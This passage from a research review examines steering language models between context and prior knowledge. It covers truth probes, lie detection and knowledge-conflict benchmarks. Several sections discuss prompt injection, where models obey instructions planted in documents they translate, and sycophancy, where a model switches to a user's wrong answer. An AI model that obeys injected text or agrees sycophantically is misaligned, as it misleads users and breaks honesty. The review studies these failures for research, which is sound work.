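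*Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that could be used to test whether deferring to context is the same as following instructions. Suppose a user wants a translation of an email that includes the sentence "Reply only with the word yes". The benchmark distinguishes between models that translate the sentence, obey it or leave it out. Across 48 configurations, no model or defence was both secure against injected instructions and faithful to the text. The most faithful model scored 96.5% on fidelity and 47.8% on security, while the most secure defences scored 99.3% on security and at most 73.9% on fidelity.

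A shared control for deference to context and obedience to instructions would produce a trade-off like this, but so would crude defences. Hermon and colleagues found that the defences work largely by suppressing untrusted text, which would reduce fidelity regardless of the model's internal structure.

How often a model follows instructions also depends on its ability to carry them out. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) planted instructions in passages and measured how often Qwen3 models abandoned their task to follow them. For one instruction, the rate was 26% in the 1.7B model, 74% in the 4B model and 95% in the 32B model. The smallest model stayed on task mainly because it couldn't carry out the planted instruction. So if steering made a weak model more inclined to follow instructions, a test might still show no increase in how often it followed them.

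A test could also use harmless text, which is less likely to trigger any defenses a model has learned against attacks. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) uses leftover text such as to-do notes and formatting hints, and likewise reports that robustness gets worse with scale.

A model might also obey a document because it mistakes part of the text for a request from the user. *ASIDE* (2025) extracted a direction that represents whether the input is an instruction, by contrasting prompts that contain instructions with text that doesn't. In an ordinary model, this direction was wrongly active on 12% of data tokens. If steering towards context increased that share, the model could obey documents more often because it misclassified their text, without relying more on their claims.

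### Crossing the instruction with the steering

An experimenter would separate deference to context from instruction following by varying the instruction and the steering independently. Each question would come with a false passage and either an instruction to use only the passage, an instruction to ignore it, or no instruction about sources. The experimenter would run every prompt without steering, with the model steered towards the context, and with the model steered towards its prior knowledge. Half of the prompts would also contain an instruction unrelated to facts, such as answering in capital letters. The table gives the predicted effect of steering towards the context.

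| Instruction in the prompt | If the direction sets the source | If the direction sets obedience |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the passage | "London" more often | "London" more often |
| Ignore the passage | "London" more often | "Paris" more often |
| Answer in capital letters | No change in capitals | Capitals more often |

A mixed result, with more "London" answers under "Ignore the passage" but also more capitals, would suggest that the direction increases the influence of the whole prompt. Steering towards prior knowledge should reverse each effect.

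Steering both by addition and by replacement would be worthwhile. Minder and colleagues removed the instruction when they steered, so their results don't show what happens when the instruction and the steering conflict. If their fine-tuned Llama model answered "London" when the coordinate was replaced with 6, despite an instruction to ignore the context, the instruction would seem to work mostly through u. If it still answered "Paris", the instruction would be affecting the answer by some means other than u. Addition keeps the instruction's contribution along u, so it is better for measuring how the instruction and the steering combine.

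The scoring should distinguish a model that disobeys an instruction from one that steering has damaged. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) records whether an answer is of the type the instruction asks for, even if it is wrong. For example, "Rome" is a wrong answer to the question about France, but it is still a city. If a steered model stops naming cities altogether, it can probably no longer do the task, and its other failures shouldn't count as a change in deference or obedience.

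The experiment would also need far more than 500 prompts to detect effects as small as Llama's 1.4 points on IFEval. If steering changed the outcome on 10% of prompts, the experiment would need about 4,000 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting such an effect at the 5% significance level.

Another condition could test instructions inside documents by moving the request for capital letters from the user's message to the passage, with everything else the same. If steering towards the context produced more capitals only when the request was in the passage, the model would be deferring to the document's instructions as well as its claims, without becoming more obedient to the user.

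## How deferring to context relates to honesty

A model that gives London as the capital of France may be following an instruction, accepting a false claim, playing a role or humouring a user. Judging whether the answer is dishonest requires separating the claims in the prompt, what the model represents as true, and the model's answer. The prompt and the answer can be read directly, but researchers have to use the model's activations to infer what it represents as true, and the evidence on how context affects that representation is mixed.

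### Four ways to answer "London"

In the simplest case, a passage names London as the capital of France and the user tells the model to answer only from the passage. Without that instruction, the same passage may lead the model to a wrong answer. A model may also say London as part of a fiction, for instance when it plays a tour guide in a novel where London is the French capital. In another case, there is no passage, but a user who claims a doctorate in geography believes the capital is London. A model that agrees with this user against its own knowledge is being sycophantic.

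In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) compare two definitions of lying. Under the usual definition, an AI lies if it states something it believes to be false. They instead define a lie as a statement that contradicts the AI's default belief, meaning the answer it consistently gives as an ordinary helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They establish this belief by sampling five answers to each question. The table applies both definitions to a model whose default answer is "Paris".

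| Why the model says "London" | Lie if it states what it believes to be false? | Lie if it contradicts its default belief? |
|---|---|---|
| Told to answer from the passage | No, if the answer only reports the passage | No, if the answer only reports the passage |
| Misled by the passage | Only if it still represents Paris as the capital | Yes |
| Playing along with a fiction | No, if role-play doesn't count as sincere assertion | Yes |
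| Agreeing with the user | Only if it still represents Paris as the capital | Yes |

The default-belief definition is easier to apply, since an experimenter only has to ask the question again in a fresh conversation. But it counts a model as lying even when the passage has completely persuaded it of something false. Von Klinski and colleagues chose this definition because a false statement can harm a user whether or not the model believed it. That is a good reason to flag the statement, but the usual definition is closer to what people mean by honesty.

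The answer is "London" in all four cases, so a reader can't tell from the answer alone which case produced it. If the model was misled or agreed with the user, whether the answer is honest under the usual definition depends entirely on what the model represents as true. A model could avoid some of the ambiguity by writing "According to the passage, London", which is honest under both definitions.

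### What a truth probe measures

A truth probe is a classifier trained on a model's activations to distinguish true statements from false ones. It usually computes a score w·h + b, where h is the activation and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The vector w gives a truth direction, and a higher score means the activation looks more like those from true statements.

Suppose a model answers "London" because its prompt contains the false claim that London is the capital of France. On one view, the context-versus-prior coordinate only selects which answer the model reports. The model still represents Paris as the capital, so steering it towards prior knowledge could recover that answer. On another view, the context changes what the model represents as true. The answer "London" is then an honest mistake, and steering the model back to "Paris" would either change its representation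 or make it output something it represents as false.

### Role-play that leaves the representation mostly intact

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, provide the best evidence for the first view. They had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play 15 historical characters, including Darwin, and tested false statements that each character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". They compared these with other false statements, on the same topics, that the character would have rejected. They trained the probe on 800 true and 800 false statements unrelated to the characters.

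When a prompt described the character, Llama adopted the identity in every test, but its representation of truth changed little. Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character also had a small effect. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true statement scores 1, it raised the score of the character's false beliefs from about 0.38 to 0.43. The starting score may have been well above 0 because past scientific beliefs sound more plausible than ordinary falsehoods.

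The probe is sensitive enough to detect a change in the Llama model when training produces one. Sturgeon and colleagues found a much larger change than the small one above in models with emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data makes a model behave badly in general. False claims about historical atrocities rose by 0.28 in the misaligned Llama model.

The models' behaviour was consistent with this. When challenged with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", the fine-tuned Llama characters defended their false beliefs 14.2% of the time and statements that were true both then and now 64.9% of the time. They often retracted a claim while staying in character.

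Role-play did somewhat affect the representation. For all 15 characters, compared with no prompt, prompting raised the scores of false statements the character would have believed relative to those it would have rejected. The study is limited evidence about context, however, because its prompts described a character's identity, era and knowledge without supplying a passage that asserted the false claim, whereas a passage about London gives the model direct, if false, evidence.

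### Conversations that reverse the probe

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the main evidence for the second view in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They asked yes/no questions, mainly with Gemma 3 27B, supplied each answer in turn, and read the probe at the answer token. Their margin is the probe's score for the factual answer minus its score for the false one, summed over questions. If "Yes" scores 2 and "No" scores −3 for "Is Paris the capital of France?", that question contributes 5 to the margin, or −5 if context swaps the scores.

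In a warm-up experiment, Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day" and it should give the opposite of each real answer. The model's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, and the probe's margin became negative. The margin probably changed because the probe had learned to detect which answer the prompt called for, which is normally the true one, and not because the model's beliefs about basic science had changed. They therefore trained a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that it had to identify the factual answer in either case.

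The new probe still reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness. In another, it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. After the chakras conversation, the probe's accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to 0%, and the margin for those questions became negative. Its accuracy on general facts was largely unaffected, at 95.0%. Most of the conversations were scripts the model had not produced, but one it did take part in had a similar effect.

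Two other results are evidence against a lasting change of belief. When a script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the probe's reading swung back and forth with the side the model was playing. The readings changed much less after science-fiction stories, and a story about a civilisation inside the sun had almost no effect. Lampinen and colleagues take these results to mean that the representation follows the role the model is playing.

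Both studies therefore find that explicit pretence has little effect on the representation of truth, though the opposite day results show that this depends on the probe. The studies differ on what happens when the model plays a part, but they also used different models, probes and prompts. In the conversations that reversed the probe, the model had already made claims, whereas a character prompt only described who the model should be. A false passage, by contrast, states a claim as fact before the model has said anything.

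*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), which is closer to the case of a false passage, tested four models on whether a sentence was true, given a context that supported or contradicted it. The context moved the sentence's position along the truth direction, as the second view predicts, but contexts that should have made no difference also had a sizeable effect. Moving a premise along the direction also shifted related statements. For example, if the model accepted London as the capital of France, it might also score "The French parliament meets in London" as more likely to be true.

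### When a probe follows something other than truth

If a probe has learned to detect something that usually accompanies truth, its output can reverse without any change in what the model represents as true. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight existing probes for this problem, using 8,916 answers from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered each question twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once as one of 15 characters who would get it wrong, such as a flat-earther.

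In this dataset, the character prompt comes with every false answer and never with a true one, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also placed both answers after the same character prompt. Many of the probes failed to flag the character's falsehoods, especially in this harder test. Three further datasets separate truth from things that normally go with it, and all three confounds could affect the London example:

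- **Likelihood.** Examples in the prompt make a false answer more probable than the true one. A passage about London has the same effect on "London".
- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes a character who privately holds a false belief but is free not to state it. A probe might follow the character's belief and not the assistant's.
- **Compliance.** The model must answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, but only the wrong answer, "[11]", has them. In the same way, "London" complies with an instruction to use only the passage.

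Every earlier probe failed at least one of these tests. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on elementary facts, including examples where the true answer broke an instruction. It passed all three tests and separated true from false answers best overall. Information about the default answer therefore remains during role-play, at least in a form that a suitable probe can read. This supports the first view but doesn't refute the second, because a model could have one representation that follows the context and another that keeps the default answer.

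It's also unclear whether the model uses the information that the new probe reads. Shih and colleagues learned a direction for the authority of a claim on facts about US states and tested it on facts about countries, and vice versa. In both cases, the direction distinguished high from low authority almost perfectly. Changing the claim's authority changed how often the model followed the context by 45 to 49 percentage points, but intervening along the direction at any one layer changed this by at most about 4 points. Similarly, a probe may find "Paris" in a model's activations even when the model's answer no longer depends on it.

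### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a hard case for truth probes. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B science and mathematics questions, then repeated them with a biography describing the user as an expert who preferred a particular answer. They counted a response as a sycophantic lie when the model switched to the user's answer. The comparison cases had the same question and biography, but the model kept its original answer.

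Probes trained on other kinds of truth, including empirical facts and logic, had an AUROC of about 0.55 on this task, meaning they ranked a random honest answer above a random lie about 55% of the time, where chance is 50%. A probe trained on sycophancy scored above 0.95, so the activations distinguish a switched answer from an unchanged one. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model represents sycophantic lies along different directions from other falsehoods. Another explanation is that the expert may have changed what the model represented as true.

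That distinction may not indicate lying, though. An unsure model has good reason to change its answer when an expert disagrees, and the probe could be detecting that uncertainty. Showing that a switch was a lie would require evidence that the model still represented its first answer as true.

Post-training seems to widen the separation. Probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base version of the 70B Llama model but only 0.62 in the chat version. Du and colleagues found that the truth direction persists after instruction tuning, but the direction for ordinary facts may persist while becoming less useful for detecting sycophancy.

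If the same direction controlled deference to passages and to users, steering a model towards its prior knowledge should also reduce sycophancy. Shih and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5-7B, directions learned from a source's credibility also affected how the model responded to several other signs of authority. But changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" shifted its answers by only about one percentage point. So a user's claimed expertise may draw on the same direction as a passage's authority, while the user's confidence alone may have little effect.

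Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, studied how an intervention on one behaviour affects others. They tested refusal and sycophancy in six instruct models, but did not test a context direction. Their most detailed results concern five categories of request, such as harmful or copyrighted material. For each category, they found a two-dimensional subspace from the difference between prompts that encourage refusal and prompts that encourage compliance. They removed this subspace from the model's activations and measured the change in the log-probability of "REFUSE" relative to "COMPLY".

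| Model | Change in the same category | Average change in the other categories |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.06 | 3.71 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.03 | 4.73 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.11 | 2.99 |

Removing the subspaces affected other categories more than 90% as much as the intended one. This is less surprising given that every category uses the same two answers, and the removed subspaces included the part that the categories share for choosing between them. Sharma and colleagues report broadly similar patterns for sycophancy, but these results don't show that a context direction would affect sycophancy.

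Their results suggest how to test for a link between deference to context and sycophancy. Their measure of overlap between two subspaces is the average squared cosine of the angles between them, which for two single directions is just the squared cosine. This overlap didn't reliably predict the size of the side effects, and intervening on one category often affected another much more than the reverse. An experimenter would therefore have to steer along both a context direction and a sycophancy direction, measuring both behaviours each time, rather than only compare the directions.

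The literature also seems to lack the reverse experiment, which would steer a model along a truth direction and measure how closely it follows a supplied passage. Ying and colleagues did steer along truth directions, but they measured confidence in correct answers. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised that confidence, while the most general direction slightly lowered it.

### Using prior-knowledge steering to find out what a model knows

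Steering a model towards its prior knowledge often recovers the answer it would have given without the passage. If the passage is easy to remove, asking the question without it is simpler. Steering would be more useful when the false claim runs through a long conversation or when the user's opinion is part of the question. But Lampinen and colleagues found that the same steering had opposite effects at different points in some conversations, so a setting chosen on short prompts might fail in long conversations.

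A successful result also doesn't favour either view of the direction, because the fact about Paris remains in the model's weights whatever the passage does to its activations. Minder and colleagues steer Llama at layer 16, and their evidence suggests that later layers retrieve the answer. Steering could therefore cause those layers to retrieve "Paris" even if the model had represented London as the capital up to layer 16. The result would show that the model has stored the fact, but not what it represented as true when it output "London".

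The recovered answer may not be true, either. Kazakhstan's capital was called Nur-Sultan from 2019 to 2022, when it became Astana again. A model trained on text from 2021 would learn the name Nur-Sultan, and a newer document in its context would correct it. Steering the model towards its prior knowledge would bring back "Nur-Sultan", which is outdated but honest by the usual definition.

Experiments on knowledge conflicts tend not to show how often steering would make a model replace a correct answer from the passage with a wrong one from memory. Lou and colleagues test only questions that the model answers correctly without the passage, so the model's prior answer is always true in their data. Von Klinski and colleagues likewise discard questions that the default assistant gets wrong. These choices do make the experiments easier to interpret.

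Truth probes have a related problem. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that labels based on real-world truth are poor substitutes for what a model knows. If a model has never encountered Bissau, the capital of Guinea-Bissau, a statement about the city is neither true nor false according to the model's knowledge. Most probes have no output for this case. A score of 0.5 could mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe can't detect the relevant information.

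Steering can be useful even though it doesn't show which answer is true. If a model gives different answers when steered towards the context and towards its prior knowledge, the two sources probably disagree, and a person can check both.

### Reading a truth probe while setting the coordinate

The most direct test of the two views is to set the context-versus-prior coordinate and check whether a truth probe's output changes. Neither Minder and colleagues nor Lou and colleagues report this test among their main results, and the truth-probe studies described above did not set this coordinate.

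The experiment could use the untuned Llama instruct model, with a false passage about France and no instruction about sources. The experimenter would set the coordinate to 6 for the context or −6 for prior knowledge, then supply "Paris" and "London" in turn as the answer. For each, a truth probe would read the activation at the answer token in a layer after the intervention. The quantity of interest is the margin

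m = score("Paris") − score("London").

The probe's position matters because the passage comes before the steered token, so steering can't change its activations. A probe on the passage would give the same reading at both settings. This would follow from the design alone, so it shouldn't be taken as support for the first view.

Reading at the steered token has the opposite problem, because setting the coordinate to c changes the probe's score there by (c − u·h)(w·u), whatever the question. If w·u is 0.1, moving the coordinate from 6 to −6 lowers the score by 1.2, even if nothing else has changed. Reading at the answer token avoids this direct effect, and taking the difference between the two answers cancels any shift that affects both equally.

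If steering changes the answer as intended, the informative outcomes are these:

| Margin when steered to the context | Margin when steered to prior knowledge | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | The model represents Paris as the capital throughout, and the coordinate selects what it reports |
| Negative | Positive | The coordinate changes what the probe measures, as well as the answer |
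| Negative | Negative | The passage has changed the representation, and the coordinate changes only what the model reports |

If both margins were negative, steering towards prior knowledge would make the model say "Paris" while representing London as the capital of France. This would count as lying on the usual definition, even though the answer is correct.

A change in the margin's sign would be the hardest result to interpret, because changing the coordinate also makes one answer more likely, and the probe might be tracking likelihood rather than truth. The experimenter should therefore use a probe that passes the tests of von Klinski and colleagues, and check that its margin is positive when there is no passage. The experimenter could also score related statements that the passage doesn't mention, such as the one about the French parliament. If steering towards the context made these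 look true as well, it would be more plausible that what the model represented as true had changed. An edit of the same size in a random direction would show how much of the change comes from disturbing the activations.

The experimenter could also record the coordinate and the margin without steering in each of the four situations that lead to "London". The coordinate might be on the context side in both a misled model and a sycophantic one. If only the sycophantic model had a positive margin, that would suggest it still represented Paris as the capital when it agreed with the user.

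## Whether steering works beyond the tasks used to find the direction

Recording the coordinate along u in a sycophantic conversation is informative only if u controls the choice of source there as well as on short factual questions. Minder and colleagues learned u from a single dataset of false passages, and Lou and colleagues built v from NQ-Swap, so either direction might work only on similar material. Researchers have since tried steering on tasks ranging from questions with one extra step of reasoning to computer programs and long chains of thought. The effect usually shrinks as the task becomes less similar to the original.

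### Questions that need a calculation

Minder and colleagues learned u on BaseFakepedia, where the passage states the false answer outright, and then used it on two other datasets without retraining it. In MultihopFakepedia, the model has to combine two statements. In one example, the passage states that London is the capital of France and that Tunis is in the same country as London, and the model has to name the country Tunis is in. The answer based on the context is France, and the answer based on the model's prior knowledge is Tunisia.

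The other dataset, Arithmetic, redefines numbers. Suppose the context is "5 = 9" and the question is (5 + 1)/2. Prior knowledge gives 6/2 = 3. Following the context means replacing the 5 with 9, which gives (9 + 1)/2 = 5. All the numbers, including the answers, lie between 0 and 9, so a model can sometimes be right by luck. In this example, it could give the context's answer by repeating the 5 in the prompt. Pair accuracy reduces the effect of lucky answers, because the model also has to answer 3 when steered towards prior knowledge.

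On both datasets, steering did about as well as a written instruction or better for the fine-tuned instruct model, the untuned instruct model and the base model with ten examples. But the written instruction also worked less well on these datasets. The fine-tuned Llama model lost a little accuracy on the multi-hop questions and a lot on arithmetic. Steering may therefore still be weaker here than on the original tasks, even where it matches the written instruction.

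Minder and colleagues found that both fine-tuning and steering worked better when the model could copy the answer from the context. For example, if the question is "(5 + 1)/2" and the context is "(5 + 1)/2 = 7", the model only has to repeat the 7. If the context is "5 + 1 = 8", the model has to divide 8 by 2 to get 4, which appears nowhere in the prompt.

This fits their account of the mechanism, in which u selects a source and later layers retrieve the answer. Attention can bring "London" to the last token from the passage, but the model has to calculate the 4 because it isn't in the passage. A low score on arithmetic could therefore come from calculation errors even if u selected the right source. For example, a model might stop using the ordinary value of 5, make a mistake in the new calculation and answer 6. Pair accuracy counts this as a failure, although the steering changed the source.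 Counting answers that match neither source would separate these mistakes from failures to change the source.

### Other sets of false passages

Lou and colleagues applied the direction v found on NQ-Swap to four other conflict datasets. The table gives the percentage of answers from the intended source, before and after steering, for three of them.

| Dataset and steering target | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
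|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacNoise, prior | 46.2 → 60.0 | 50.4 → 56.4 | 45.5 → 77.6 | 51.0 → 61.6 |
| ParaConflict, prior | 15.8 → 83.9 | 2.4 → 27.4 | 27.6 → 92.8 | 3.4 → 21.4 |
| CounterFact, prior | 35.7 → 38.9 | 26.3 → 39.8 | 48.0 → 76.8 | 32.4 → 45.5 |
| MacNoise, context | 27.0 → 34.1 | 22.6 → 33.7 | 25.6 → 43.0 | 23.8 → 45.0 |
| ParaConflict, context | 81.4 → 90.8 | 95.8 → 96.5 | 70.4 → 92.8 | 92.9 → 94.7 |
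| CounterFact, context | 60.0 → 60.7 | 67.1 → 72.7 | 48.1 → 73.3 | 65.2 → 71.9 |

With MemoTrap included, the rate rose in all 32 combinations of model, dataset and target, but by very different amounts. In Llama, steering towards prior knowledge added 68.1 points on ParaConflict and 3.2 on CounterFact.

One reason may be the format, since ParaConflict puts a passage before a question, as NQ-Swap does, while CounterFact puts the false claim in a short phrase and ends with an unfinished sentence. The large gain on ParaConflict is also the one that the two control directions mostly reproduced, so much of it probably comes from the part of v that reflects whether a passage is present. But neither reason explains the results for Gemma, where v worked well on CounterFact in both directions.

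Two further tests each changed one thing, first the kind of fact and then the form of the context. CounterFact groups its facts by relation, and Lou and colleagues learned directions from six of them: citizenship, manufacturer, occupation, religion, sport and broadcaster. Each direction also shifted answers about the other relations, so the directions can't just encode words to do with sport or religion. As mentioned earlier, a direction learned from one-sentence claims also worked on coherent paragraphs. This held for most categories of fact in Llama and in the other three models.

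### Steering strength and lost outputs

The steering may also have been too weak for CounterFact. When Lou and colleagues tried several strengths on Llama, the rate of prior answers on CounterFact reached 48.1% at α = 3. They write that they chose α on NQ-Swap alone, but their results from this check mark different "selected" values for different datasets: 1.6 for ParaConflict and MacNoise, 2.8 for MemoTrap and 3.0 for CounterFact. In all eight combinations of dataset and target, the selected value gives the best score shown, which would be very unlikely if those datasets had played no part in the choice. Llama's six scores in the table above, and its two on MemoTrap, are all lower than the matching scores in this check, as expected if they came from a setting fixed in advance.

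The same check shows that strong steering reduces the number of valid outputs, which is a more serious problem. On MemoTrap, Llama produced 624 valid outputs without steering and 465 at α = 2.8. The reported rate of 85.6% must be a share of the 465, because 85.6% of 624 is 534, which is more than 465. The last column below counts every lost output as a failure.

| Dataset and steering target | Unsteered (%) | Steered, valid outputs (%) | Outputs lost (%) | Steered, all prompts (%) |
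|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict, prior | 15.9 | 85.6 | 1 | 84.4 |
| MacNoise, prior | 46.7 | 72.4 | 28 | 51.8 |
| MemoTrap, prior | 67.0 | 85.6 | 25 | 63.8 |
| CounterFact, prior | 36.1 | 48.1 | 28 | 34.9 |
| ParaConflict, context | 81.8 | 98.8 | 24 | 74.6 |
| MacNoise, context | 27.3 | 43.8 | 33 | 29.5 |
| MemoTrap, context | 30.1 | 58.0 | 8 | 53.1 |
| CounterFact, context | 60.8 | 63.0 | 7 | 58.5 |

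By this count, steering lowers four of the eight rates. The only gains that remain large are towards prior knowledge on ParaConflict and towards the context on MemoTrap.

The last column may be too harsh. Lou and colleagues don't explain what makes an output invalid, and on MacNoise the number of valid outputs drops from 706 at α = −1.4 to 147 at α = −1.6. The text may have become unusable, or a run may have stopped early. The difference matters because steering isn't a practical way to control a model if it makes a quarter of the outputs unusable.

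### Retrieved documents and long conversations

Lou and colleagues then tested steering on tasks that resemble real applications, again using the v from NQ-Swap. RGB and CRAG provide retrieved documents, while LoCoMo, LoCoMo-Plus and LongMemEval contain questions about earlier conversations. The scores below use each benchmark's own scale, with a maximum of 100.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
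|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB | 62.0 → 82.0 | 72.0 → 79.0 | 71.0 → 88.0 | 81.0 → 86.0 |
| CRAG | 23.7 → 25.8 | 27.5 → 30.0 | 26.6 → 27.7 | 27.3 → 28.5 |
| LoCoMo | 8.5 → 13.2 | 9.8 → 13.1 | 8.8 → 10.5 | 9.4 → 10.7 |
| LoCoMo-Plus | 32.7 → 36.7 | 28.2 → 45.4 | 9.2 → 17.2 | 32.7 → 35.9 |
| LongMemEval | 43.2 → 45.4 | 42.8 → 43.8 | 42.0 → 44.2 | 40.2 → 41.6 |

Steering raises scores most on RGB in every model except Qwen3, probably because RGB is so similar to NQ-Swap. Each of RGB's 100 questions comes with up to three passages that support a false answer, and the scoring rewards that answer. For example, a steered model gets credit for giving the release date of GPT-3 as June 2010 instead of June 2020. The 20-point gain is evidence that v still works on another set of false passages, but it doesn't show that steering helps a model use accurate documents well.

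Even so, the gain is much larger than the 6.1 points Llama gained on NQ-Swap when steered towards the context. Scoring may explain some of the difference, since the NQ-Swap rate excludes responses that contain both answers, while RGB's judge might accept some of them. The small number of questions also makes the gains uncertain. Mistral's gain of five questions can't be significant at the 5% level in McNemar's test, even if steering made no correct answers wrong (p = 0.0625). The gains of 20 questions in Llama and 17 in Gemma are significant regardless of how many answers changed.

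RGB also helps explain the positive α in the published examples. RGB and NQ-Swap are so similar that steering in the same direction is unlikely to have opposite effects on them, so a reversed sign convention is more plausible.

CRAG is closer to what a search assistant handles. Its web snippets may be outdated or only partly relevant, and the model gets credit for the right answer. The gains are 1.1 to 2.5 points. In Llama, the random split raised the score by 1.0 point and v raised it by 2.1, so the effect specific to v may be only about a point.

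The conversation tasks are harder to interpret because the scores depend on more than finding the right fact. LoCoMo scores many of its answers by token F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of words in the response that are in the correct answer) and recall (the share of the correct answer's words that are in the response). Suppose the correct answer is "Phuket" and the model writes "Jolene went diving in Phuket last year". Recall is 1 but precision is 1/7, so F1 is 0.25. Writing only "Phuket" scores 1. Steering could therefore raise the LoCoMo score by making responses shorter. Lou and colleagues also keep only the most recent sessions that fit into 12,000 characters, so some prompts may not contain the fact, and steering towards the context could not recover it.

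LongMemEval avoids the second problem by supplying only the relevant sessions. The gains there are 1.0 to 2.2 points, or 5 to 11 questions out of 500. CK-PLUG, which adjusts next-token probabilities instead of activations, scored higher in Llama (46.8 against 45.4) and Qwen3 (44.1 against 43.8), although Lou and colleagues print their own scores in bold. An appendix also overstates some of Llama's gains. It reports 3.0 points for LongMemEval and 5.0 for LoCoMo-Plus, but the gains calculated from the scores are 2.2 and 4.0.

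Among the conversation tasks, LoCoMo-Plus has the largest gain, 17.2 points in Qwen3. It tests whether a response to a new message takes account of something mentioned earlier, such as a peanut allergy that explains why someone cancelled a restaurant booking. The gain looks more like greater attention to the conversation than a preference for one source over another, because the model isn't choosing between two answers.

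ContextFocus shows how poorly results on one task can predict results on another. On NQ-Swap, it steered Llama towards the context slightly better than v did. On RGB, it reached only 69.0 in Llama, against 82.0 for v, and left Qwen3 almost unchanged at 72.1. These scores come from Lou and colleagues' own comparison, and the disagreement over SpARE shows that a baseline can do much worse when another group runs it.

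### Code with removed functions

Writing a program is a bigger change, because the model has to act on the context throughout a long output instead of giving a short answer. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) gave Python exercises to Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and recorded which functions and operators each solution used. They then repeated the exercises with a false notice, such as a notice that one of those functions had been removed. All three models mostly kept using it.

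To find a direction, Bae and colleagues subtracted the average activation on ordinary prompts from the average on conflicting ones, much as Lou and colleagues did. They then projected the difference onto the weight vector of a probe trained to detect which source an answer came from. Their success rate is the share of prompts on which steering made the model switch to the intended source, counting only prompts on which the unsteered model did not use that source.

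| Where the direction came from and where it was used | 1B (%) | 3B (%) | 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalPlus (code), same dataset | 18.5 | 20.2 | 13.8 |
| MBPPPlus (code), same dataset | 20.2 | 11.9 | 8.4 |
| Factual questions, used on code | 2.8 | 2.9 | 12.6 |

In the two smaller models, a direction learned from factual questions had almost no effect on code. In the 8B model, it worked about as well as the directions learned on code, though none of them worked well. By comparison, when Lou and colleagues steered Llama towards prior knowledge on NQ-Swap, they switched at least 35% of the responses that weren't already prior answers (23.1 of 66.3 percentage points).

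Bae and colleagues call 12.6% an improvement over a random baseline in their abstract, but in their results they give it as the success rate itself, with no random baseline alongside it. The figure also rests on very few answers. They used 100 prompts in each experiment, and the reported rates are consistent with 6 switches in 24 attempts towards prior knowledge and 8 in 87 towards the context. Some of the eight may not be real successes, because after a notice that a function has been removed, any program without that function counts as following the context, even if steering has broken the code. They tested whether unsteered programs ran correctly but report no such test for steered ones.

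In the printed formulas, steering towards prior knowledge adds a vector that points from ordinary prompts towards conflicting ones, which is the opposite sign to the one Lou and colleagues use. This may be a notation error, but if it isn't, it could be one reason for the low success rates.

Bae and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested whether probes transfer. Probes trained on factual questions usually classified the source of code answers with about 50% accuracy, which is chance. The best result was 80.65%, in the upper-middle layers of the 8B model. They conclude that small models represent the conflict differently in each domain and that a more general representation begins to appear as models grow. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but it is not yet established, because they tested only three model sizes and the 80.65% is the best result from many layers.

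### Long chains of reasoning

A model that reasons at length before answering can choose between sources many times. If one step relies on the wrong source, later steps may carry that error forward even if they add no new ones. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in three models with 7 to 11 billion parameters that reason about pictures. Their chains of reasoning averaged 520 to 868 tokens.

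Each prompt contained a conflict between two of three sources: the picture, the text and the model's prior knowledge. The benchmark treats the picture as reliable when it conflicts with the text or with prior knowledge, and prior knowledge as reliable when it conflicts with the text. Tang and colleagues used their own directions, so they tested whether steering works during long reasoning, not whether a direction found with short questions also works there.

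Steering towards the reliable source reduced errors but rarely produced a lasting increase in the number of claims the source supported. Steering towards the unreliable source had little effect or made the answers worse. Tang and colleagues attribute this to a distinction the models already make between reliable and unreliable sources. They argue that the pattern can't be an artefact of the data because it appears in three quite different models. But all three answered questions from the same benchmark, so an artefact of that benchmark could affect them all.

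Lou and colleagues' results show a similar asymmetry. On NQ-Swap and MacNoise, steering towards prior knowledge added more points than steering towards the context in every model except Qwen3. The prior answer was always true in these tests, so models may be easier to steer either towards their memory or towards the truth. Testing questions where the model's memory is outdated and the passage is correct would distinguish these explanations.

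Tang and colleagues also measured how often conflicts appeared during the model's reasoning. Under steering with a fixed vector, the rate in R1-Onevision, one of the 7B models, fell from 10% to 7% when the picture and the text disagreed, but rose from 15% to 20% when the text and prior knowledge disagreed. The second case is the closest to the work on u and v.

Another method used a probe to score possible next tokens and favoured those least likely to trigger a conflict. This cut the first rate from 10% to 2% but left the second roughly unchanged. If the same probe was also used for the measurement, some of the improvement is built in, because choosing tokens with low conflict scores lowers the measured rate whether or not the reasoning improves.

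### Failures on individual questions

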